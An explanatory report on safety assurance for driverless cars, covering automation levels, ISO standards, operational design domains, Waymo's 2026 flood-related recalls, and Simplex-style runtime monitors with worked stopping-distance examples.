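# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles: operating limits, runtime monitors, logging and certification

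## What has to be assured when software drives a car?

A driverless car is driven by software that uses data from sensors. Such cars already carry paying passengers in several cities, mostly as robotaxis. The American operator Waymo has passed 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Safety assurance means giving good grounds to believe that such a car is safe enough, both before it enters traffic and for as long as it stays there. Engineers have long known how to do this for brakes and airbags. Driving software is harder because developers train most of its behaviour on examples instead of writing it by hand, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

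### Assistance and automation

Many cars on sale can steer and brake by themselves without being driverless in this sense. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice, provides the usual dividing line. It sorts driving features into six levels according to the roles of the human and the system. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system controls steering, speed or both, while the human watches the road and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system must handle problems without human help, but it operates only within stated conditions. A Level 5 car, which nobody has built, would drive itself without those limits.

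The design determines the roles, regardless of how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the speed is negligent but still the driver. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only momentarily and leaves the human's job unchanged. For assurance, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the maker can point to a human as the last safeguard, however unreliable. That safeguard weakens at Level 3 and is gone at Level 4.

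The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, divides the dynamic driving task into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions, such as braking for a hazard, happen over milliseconds, while tactical ones, such as choosing a lane or a gap, take seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the task.

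### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car will cover that distance in a little over two seconds. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), developers spent more than two decades dividing the work of responding to such events among separate subsystems for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

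The first stage is sensing. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene; cameras supply colour and the text on signs; radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Perception turns these measurements into a list of objects, which should include any pedestrian's position and velocity. Prediction then assigns likelihoods to what the pedestrian may do next, such as keep crossing, freeze or step back, and planning picks a trajectory for the car, perhaps braking hard within the lane. Control converts that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. An error in an early stage can make all the later stages' outputs wrong. If perception labels the pedestrian as a drifting plastic bag, the car may hit them even if prediction and planning work perfectly.

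More stages of this chain now use machine learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which perception, prediction and planning are all learned. It uses a learned encoder to fuse camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a learned decoder to predict other road users' movements and generate the car's own trajectories. Control usually relies more on conventional engineering.

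An end-to-end system goes further and replaces the stages with one model. *WOD-E2E* (2025), the paper behind a Waymo research dataset, describes this as mapping raw sensor inputs directly to control outputs. In the purest version, the system never lists the pedestrian as an object and goes directly from pixels to braking. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, such networks had begun to outperform modular ones on measures of performance and passenger comfort by 2024–2025. The same paper counts Tesla's robotaxis, which started in Austin in June 2025 using only cameras as sensors, among the end-to-end systems.

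After a near miss, an engineer can check whether a modular system's perception component detected the pedestrian, but a pure end-to-end network has no such intermediate output to inspect. Waymo gives this as its reason for rejecting the pure end-to-end design. It trains its own components jointly, so an error in the final trajectory corrects even the earliest layers, but the components also output readable objects and road layouts that a separate onboard layer can use for checking. Waymo is arguing for its own product, and it explains that the components also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning. The readable outputs therefore don't capture everything that shapes the trajectory.

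### Why ordinary verification falls short

Developers of conventional safety software follow a process that engineers draw as a V. Down the left side, they write what the system must do and break this into smaller requirements until each piece of code has its own. Up the right side, they test each piece, and then the whole system, against those requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's main standard for safety-related electronics, pointed out that this process assumes a complete specification of every component, and asked what that specification would be for software that recognises pedestrians.

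The dictionary does little to specify what software must recognise as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", and finds that it needs rewriting. Taken literally, it excludes a wheelchair user, a child on a scooter and someone who has fallen in the road. Replacing it with "person" includes them but does not settle which patterns of pixels count as a person at 60 metres, in rain, half hidden by a van. Pedestrians are also only one part of road situations, which combine people, vehicles, weather, signs and temporary works in more ways than anyone can enumerate.

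The white paper accepts that training data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that data is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because a training set is necessarily incomplete, nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the car will meet, and a network may learn accidental details of its examples. The two positions are closer than they look, since the white paper also requires the data to be representative, which developers cannot demonstrate for an open road. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, so tests of perception are in general incomplete, however many are run.

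Some of the old method still applies. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* notes that a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is clear enough to trace to the hazard it addresses, and engineers can add partial specifications underneath it. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can discard any detected "pedestrian" that is. This filter removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch the more dangerous error, which is when the network misses a person.

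A reviewer cannot determine how a neural network will behave by reading its code. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that triggers the brakes and the condition attached to it. A neural network's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and its response to a pedestrian depends on millions of numerical weights set during training, none of which a reviewer can read as a rule. However, according to a summary by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, a UN document on AI in vehicles states that regulated safety systems do not continue learning in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate again.

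### Broken, or not good enough

Two things can go wrong when the pedestrian steps out, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a car industry standard for each.

A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian because a part malfunctions, as when a short circuit cuts the power to the forward camera. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such faults. The car can also fail to brake when every part works as designed, as when a low sun floods the camera image and the network does not detect the pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers this second case. It calls the goal safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short. The European Commission uses the term "operational safety" for much the same idea and gives missed detections, fog, shadows and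 sunlight as examples. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the older standard, ISO 26262, could not simply be extended to the second case because it does not account for a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings.

Malfunctions and insufficiencies need different remedies. Engineers guard against a malfunction by installing a spare and a self-test that detects the fault. These measures help little with an insufficiency. If sun glare makes a camera miss a pedestrian, a second camera of the same type pointing in the same direction may well miss the pedestrian too, and the self-test will find no fault in either camera.

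Even this pair of standards does not fit learned components well. If annotators mislabel some training images and the network misses people in dark clothing as a result, nothing in the car has broken, but better data management could have caught the mistake. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses such cases. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, with a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its source. It defines a separate engineering life cycle for datasets, covering requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It also gives guidance for the period after release, including periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and renewed validation after retraining.

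ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument specific to each project instead of setting a pass mark. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, given the range of applications and the speed of change. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, judge ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. They turn to UL 4600 and ISO 5083, which also call for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

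### Safe compared with whom?

Functional safety and SOTIF both depend on the meaning of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines it as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. No regulator takes the phrase to mean any risk at all. The Commission's definition doesn't specify who is driving the manual vehicle, and average human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

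The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems closes that gap by making a competent and careful human driver the minimum standard. UN News (2026) reports that the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, support it. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the depositary notice that the United Nations (2026) circulated in July, it counts as adopted unless contracting parties object within six months. Britain proposes the same standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, emphasises that careful and competent driving is a higher standard than average driving, but acknowledges that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of it.

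Safety is hard to measure by counting crashes. The British consultation did not set a numerical target because small early fleets will not produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions, human crash rates vary by type of road, and police records are unreliable in some regions. Crash figures also arrive after the authority has already had to decide.

Another way is to model a careful driver with equations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two such models, meant to indicate which crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, all involving another vehicle cutting in ahead. They reconstructed the events and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's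 response.

The first model starts to react when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits a fixed 1.15 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers about 32 metres, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the events where it braked, it did so a median of half a second later than the humans, and it crashed in three events that they had escaped. All three involved a vehicle moving sideways quickly, which the model does not take into account. The second model projects the paths of both vehicles and avoided every crash, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans. In one event it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

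The sample slightly favours the human drivers because it contains only events in which they avoided a crash. The effect is probably small, since just three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average, or worse, than to careful and competent, which makes the first model's late braking harder to justify. During approval, an ADS can be excused for a crash that a good driver would have avoided if the benchmark brakes too late, or blamed for a crash that no human could have prevented if the benchmark brakes at every wobble.

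A third approach is to judge a car's conduct, as a driving examiner does. British agencies have adapted their examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering using a driver good enough to enter examiner training as its reference. This approach can be used before a car has any crash record. But *Automated vehicles* assumes that a fleet of cars that behave carefully will be as safe as careful drivers. Skill in ordinary traffic probably goes along with skill in an emergency for people, but this is less certain for a trained network. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance for the UN regulation would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, with no single approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard using different measurements.

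### Ways of gaining assurance

Developers and regulators combine several partial methods because they have no complete specification to test against and no settled measure of success. They limit the car to an operational design domain (ODD), which might exclude snow or certain roads, so that there are fewer situations to consider. A runtime monitor checks the learned software while the car is moving and can restrict or replace its commands. Designers also plan a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue. Simulation, test tracks and road miles provide evidence, and the safety case links that evidence to a claim. In Europe an authority must approve the vehicle type before sale, whereas in the United States the maker itself certifies that the vehicle meets the federal standards. Once the cars are in use, onboard recorders and incident reports reveal situations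 that nobody foresaw, involving pedestrians, glare or road layouts, and the maker corrects the software or recalls the cars.

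## How do operating limits keep the car within conditions it can handle?

A developer with little evidence about how its car handles snow can leave snow out of the operational design domain (ODD), so the safety argument doesn't have to cover it. The developer then also needs a way to keep the car off the road when it snows, which is harder than writing down the limit.

### Writing the limits down

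PAS 1883, issued by the British standards body BSI in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503, issued in 2023, provide a vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Both sort the attributes of an ODD into three classes. Scenery covers the area, types of road and junction, lane markings, tunnels, roadworks and road surface conditions. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke, and radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, including the car itself, whose top speed is part of its ODD.

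The standards give the headings and the developer fills in the values. For an imaginary city robotaxi, a short ODD might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside it | How the limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery: area | Mapped city centre, 60 km² | Everywhere else | Map and routing |
| Scenery: road type | Paved streets | Freeways, unpaved tracks | Map and routing |
| Scenery: surface | Dry or wet | Ice, standing water of unknown depth | Car's sensors, weather holds |
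| Environment: rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snow | Forecasts, car's sensors |
| Environment: visibility | 150 m or more | Thicker fog or smoke | Car's sensors |
| Moving objects: traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Crowds filling the road | Event calendar, car's sensors |
| Moving objects: own speed | Up to 65 km/h | Anything faster | Speed cap in software |

A real ODD is much longer, but it is difficult to write mainly because conditions interact. The car may be able to handle 10 mm of rain an hour, or a speed of 65 km/h, but not both together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish an ODD's taxonomy (the parameters and their ranges) from its ontology (the relations among them). Experts usually write both early in development. The relations are almost impossible to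 define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather, so the description is often incomplete.

Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded set of acceptable conditions becomes a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around each point x<sub>i</sub> the method places a bell-shaped function α<sub>i</sub>(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them:

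α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α<sub>i</sub>(x))

A new set of conditions x counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its score, α(x), reaches a threshold. The score combines the values at x of bell-shaped curves centred on recorded points. If x lies near two recorded points whose curves have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Developers decide how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding acceptable conditions, then use held-back data to set the threshold accordingly. If they also have examples of unacceptable conditions and one scores too high, the method shrinks the curve that contributes most to its score. It repeats this step until every such example falls clearly outside the ODD.

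A table that lists a separate range for each condition allows the heaviest permitted rain at the highest permitted speed, even if no car has ever driven in both at once. The data-based version allows that combination only if recorded points lie near it. But Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, not on cars, and people still have to choose the variables and decide which records count as acceptable. The method can't set a limit on a variable that nobody recorded, such as the depth of water on the road.

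### What the EU requires at the boundary

For approval in the EU, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the automated driving system (ADS) itself to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD). The ADS must determine whether conditions allow it to switch on, detect and respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when the car will leave the ODD. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, but the ADS must recognise conditions including rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. When the car reaches a boundary, the ADS must stop it with a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any operator on board or at a remote centre.

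A car that anticipates the edge of its operating limits can take a detour instead of stopping. If the map shows a freeway ahead that is outside those limits, the car can turn off at an earlier junction. If it meets a fog bank without warning, it has to stop at the edge of the fog or inside it, where drivers coming up behind may not see it. The regulation sets no minimum warning time, so the manufacturer and the authority have to decide how much warning is enough.

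The list does not include water on the road. It is open-ended, so a manufacturer may add flooding, but a car could recognise every named condition and still have no limit for flooding. Measuring rain is a poor substitute for detecting water on the road, because a road can flood after the rain has stopped or when a drain blocks.

The version consolidated in March 2026 keeps these requirements. That month's amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added separate rules for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. Under one of these rules, a parking car that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a momentary positioning error, may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside.

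### Limits from outside and limits the car must sense

An operator can enforce many limits without relying on the car's view of the road. A geofence is a boundary on the map that the route planner will not cross. Waymo's San Antonio service area covered 60 square miles when it opened in February 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). An operator can also remove freeways from the permitted map so that no route includes one. Waymo stopped driving on freeways this way in November 2026, after California barred its taxis from the state's freeways over incidents at construction sites and with emergency vehicles. Dispatch software can limit service to certain hours, and an operator can stop a whole city's fleet because of the weather. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes one such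 pause, which followed an early-morning flash flood warning.

Engineers can test these external limits fairly easily, since they can check whether a planned route contains a forbidden road. The limits still depend on an accurate position, a current map and a forecast that is right for the particular street. A flood warning, for example, may cover a whole county when the water collects in one underpass.

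The car has to detect fog, glare, worn lane markings and standing water itself, so enforcing these limits depends on the same perception that the ODD is meant to protect. Suppose the limit is 150 metres of visibility and the software estimates visibility from how far away it detects objects. It would detect nothing at 150 metres either in thick fog or on an empty road in clear air, so it could not distinguish the two. A developer could train a second network to recognise fog, but that network may fail in unfamiliar fog, and somebody would have to assure it too. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

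Independent measurements can help a car detect conditions it can't handle without relying as much on its understanding of the scene. If the map shows a building 150 metres ahead and the lidar gets no return from it, the software can infer that the problem is in either the air or the sensor. A rain sensor on the windscreen provides a similarly simple check. Neither measures the depth of water on a road. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), explained that water can scatter a lidar's light and that cars typically struggle to estimate how deep a puddle is. Human drivers also struggle with this.

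### Shrinking the domain during a trip

Sensors fail and get dirty, so a car can lose abilities that a fixed ODD assumes it has. Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed that the car carry a working copy of its ODD and narrow it to match what the remaining equipment can do (*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, 2018). A car that loses a long-range sensor could then continue on slow streets instead of stopping at once, possibly in a live lane. They built an implementation to show that this could work.

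Speed gives the clearest example. A car travelling at v metres per second, which reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

A car that reacts in half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² and can detect a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead must drive no faster than 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h, to stop in time. If the detection range drops to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 39 km/h. The software then lowers the speed cap, and the route planner drops any road where traffic moves much faster than the cap.

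All of this depends on the software detecting that the range has dropped. Detection is easy when a sensor fails and stops sending data. But a camera dazzled by a low sun has no fault to detect, so runtime restriction handles malfunctions better than insufficiencies, unless the car has a separate way to measure how well it is perceiving.

### Flooded roads in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which carried it into Salado Creek. Forecasters issued two flash flood warnings for the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and 4.42 inches of rain fell at the airport. Another empty car had got stuck in high water in the city about two weeks earlier.

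Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, that on a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected floodwater it might be unable to cross and proceeded at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo said the defect was that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. In the terms of the EU rule, the car detected the condition but failed to respond properly.

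SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo's cars were designed to slow down and drive on through water because the company had over-corrected for earlier versions, some of which stopped in traffic at small puddles. This is a guess based on a video posted online, but the trade-off is real. Software that cannot measure the water's depth must risk either blocking the road for a puddle or driving into a flood.

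Waymo changed its operating limits on the day of the incident. It excluded times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo owned all the cars and had already applied the restrictions, so none had to go to a dealer. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, NHTSA classed the restrictions as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. Until Waymo had better software, it had to impose the limit externally because the cars could not yet keep to it by themselves.

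It failed in Atlanta on 20 May. An empty car got stuck in a sudden downpour before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Water also trapped a car carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, three times on one journey. She said in the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the car entered one flooded road at normal speed. If she judged the speed correctly, the car either did not detect that water or did not treat it as a hazard, which is a different failure from the one in San Antonio. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, where no forecast could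 help.

Waymo then suspended service more broadly. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and cites forecasts of more rain as one reason. On 18 November, Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of a storm and stopped service across the Bay Area after 11 a.m. That was too late for at least five cars, which the mayor said were stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Before the next storms, Waymo stopped all Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

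An early hold is probably the safest of these measures, but also the crudest. An operator that cannot rely on its cars to avoid deep water has to stop them early enough to allow for errors in the forecast, so riders lose service even on streets that stay dry.

### Conditions that nobody listed

An ODD can list only conditions that somebody has thought of, which seems to defeat its purpose on an open road. The floods are weak evidence for this objection, because Waymo had foreseen floodwater well enough for its software to detect it. The failures were in the response and the timing of the restrictions.

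A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is a better example of the objection. It affected nearly a third of the city and disabled large numbers of traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's list of conditions covered a single dark junction, where a car could ask remote staff to confirm how to proceed, but not many dark junctions at once. Many cars asked at the same time, and SFist reports that Waymo blamed the resulting stoppages on overwhelmed staff.

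Declaring every unlisted condition to be outside the ODD does not solve this, because the car would still have to detect that it had met one.

Defenders of operating limits can argue that starting with narrow limits and widening them in steps reduces exposure even to hazards that nobody has imagined. Suppose one such hazard occurs on average once every million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles in its first district would encounter it 0.1 times on average, while a fleet that opens everywhere and drives ten million miles would encounter it ten times. Fewer people are at risk before the developer learns of the problem. But the small fleet also has about a 90% chance of not encountering the hazard during its trial, so a clean record is little reason to widen the limits.

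Expanding in steps helps most when the new conditions resemble the old ones, but a new city may have weather that earlier cities lacked. Waymo's San Antonio service was about two months old when the creek swept the car away. The small service area limited how many cars were exposed there, but all 3,791 systems had the defect, including those in cities where Waymo had operated for years. Because the systems shared software, Waymo was also able to restrict them all on the same day.

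On balance, the reply justifies starting small, but it doesn't establish when to expand. Seasons complicate that decision because conditions such as snow can arrive inside a geofence that hasn't changed. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

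## How does a runtime monitor overrule a learned driver?

Operating limits restrict where and when a car drives, but its learned software can still choose a dangerous trajectory on a dry street inside the permitted area. A runtime monitor has to catch such a trajectory before the car follows it. Engineers can trust the monitor only if it is much simpler than the software it checks, so that the usual verification methods work on it.

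### A simple controller in reserve

Many monitors follow the Simplex architecture, whose principle Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a faster one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, change or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns a timer, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

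Driving is harder because nobody can check a steering command for correctness the way they can check a list. Sha's solution checks where the command leads. The monitor rejects any command that might put the vehicle in a state from which the simple controller couldn't stabilise it, and allows all others.

In a driverless car, the learned software would be the advanced controller. The baseline controller might be a short, verified program that brakes in the lane. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, define exactly when control should pass between them. A state of the car, meaning its position, speed and so on, is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over there and keep the car safe from then on, with no time limit. At regular intervals, the switching logic does the following:

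1. It samples the car's state and the advanced controller's current command.
2. It computes every state that the car could reach under that command before the next check.
3. If any of those states is unsafe, or if the car might no longer be in a recoverable state at the next check, it hands over to the baseline controller.
4. Otherwise it leaves the advanced controller in charge.

The proof that this works starts with the car in a recoverable state. If a check passes, the car will stay safe until the next check and will still be recoverable then. If a check fails, the car is still in a recoverable state, so the baseline controller can take over. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it applies to a neural network as well as to any other program.

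The hard part is working out which states are recoverable. Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function B(x) of the car's state x. It is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and it cannot increase while the baseline controller is driving. A car that starts with B(x) at or below zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state under that controller. They worked out certificates for a water tank and for a car that obeys a stop sign, both far simpler than driving on a city street. Their proof also assumes that the hardware works.

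Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary one uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, reports Sha's finding that building several versions of a component can raise or lower reliability, depending on how they are combined, and that having a simple and reliable core matters most.

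Car engineers often call a closely related pattern "doer and checker". The doer proposes an action, and a checker built to a higher standard approves or blocks it. The checker only has to recognise unacceptable commands, so it doesn't need to be able to drive well. But a car keeps rolling when the checker blocks a command, so the pattern also needs a way to stop the car. With that added, the pattern is much the same as Simplex, which also specifies how early the handover must come.

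### Braking with 22 metres left

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 6 m/s². By the stopping formula used earlier for speed limits, it needs:

15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 1.5 metres between checks. At each check, the monitor has to calculate whether the car could still stop in time if braking began at the next one.

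| Distance to obstacle | Distance at next check | At least 21.75 m? | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 m | 23.5 m | Yes | Leaves the learned software in control |
| 23.5 m | 22.0 m | Yes | Leaves the learned software in control |
| 22.0 m | 20.5 m | No | Brakes |

The car stops 25 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the monitor had compared only the current distance with 21.75 metres, it would have let the car continue at 22 metres and braked at 20.5. The car would then have hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

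This calculation assumes that the monitor receives the learned software's current command, which is to hold a steady speed. If the monitor has to allow for acceleration of up to 3 m/s², it must brake one check earlier, at 23.5 metres. Yang and colleagues make the general point that switching logic is less conservative when it uses the current command.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor's assumed braking rate being accurate. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 31 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 6 m/s² brakes 9 metres too late. For moving obstacles, the monitor also needs assumptions about what other road users might do. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal driving rules, is one source of such assumptions.

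### What a monitor can check

The braking example is a trajectory check. The monitor tests the planner's proposed path against limits, such as the distance to other objects, the time to a collision or the edge of the road. The check can be short and readable, but it covers only the objects in the data it receives.

Other monitors check whether the driving system itself is working well. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. Safety engineers would like to know the probability that the software is missing the pedestrian, but the car cannot measure this while driving. It can measure substitutes, such as how much several versions of a network disagree about the same image, and track outside factors known to affect perception, including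 time of day, weather and the car's speed. Schubert and colleagues report that the robotaxi company Zoox has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle and that Waymo applies comparable principles, but they know of no public account of how companies choose what to measure.

Self-diagnosis also has to cover timing. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the software and processors that run neural networks are designed for average speed rather than worst-case speed, so output delays can vary widely. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 4.5 metres during a 0.3-second delay. A monitor therefore needs a timer like the one in Sha's sorting example.

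A third kind of monitor checks for unfamiliar input. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds scenes like those in its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the driving software may also handle the scene badly. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A harmless cyclist doing a wheelie may trigger the detector, and the driving software can miss a pedestrian in a scene that looks ordinary. The detector also needs its own assurance, as a learned fog detector does.

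### Two designs from 2026

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines self-diagnosis with a detector of unfamiliar input. Several different AI models each produce a list of objects from the sensor data. A function monitor compares these lists inside a "safe zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's size, speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the lists differ by more than a set amount, a voter drops the outlier. An anomaly monitor looks for objects or behaviour outside the training data. When it finds any, the system switches to a simple program that groups lidar points and classifies them by shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Either monitor can also trigger an emergency stop and save the data for retraining, and a remote operator can step in.

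The team tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not recognise any vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the monitor could not determine which was right.

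To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the road. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position, so the monitor flagged an anomaly and the car stopped. The team retrained the perception model on the recorded scene and repeated the test. This time the model recognised a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. The second test shows that the model learned this scene, but not that it would recognise a different person lying in a different road. Aslam and colleagues also don't report how the rest of the driving system responded to the pedestrian once the monitor no longer forced a stop.

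They describe the tests as qualitative and give no rates of missed hazards or false alarms. They also did not test the switch to the simpler lidar program, which is the part of the design closest to Simplex. That program might not classify a person lying down as a pedestrian, because their shape is not much like an upright cylinder, but it should still detect that something is there.

The other design deals with commands that are dangerous or wrong but don't lead to an immediate crash. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gives the examples of skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area and choosing a route that the car cannot finish on its remaining fuel budget. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state breaks a driving-safety limit or a condition of the trip. A fallback controller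 then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

Each of several methods was tested in 108 simulated drives with deliberately inserted faulty high-level commands. With no monitor, 44% of the drives succeeded. The success rate was also 44% with a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety, and that monitor detected none of the trip-level faults. The new monitor raised success to 73% and cut the share of drives that entered restricted areas from 31% to 15%. In a smaller trial with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

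Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests why this matters on real roads. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven incidents in October and November 2026 in which the company's cars entered closed lanes without a collision. A monitor that checks only for collisions may allow a car to drive down an empty closed lane. But Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the commands, not into perception, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform if the car failed to recognise that a lane was closed.

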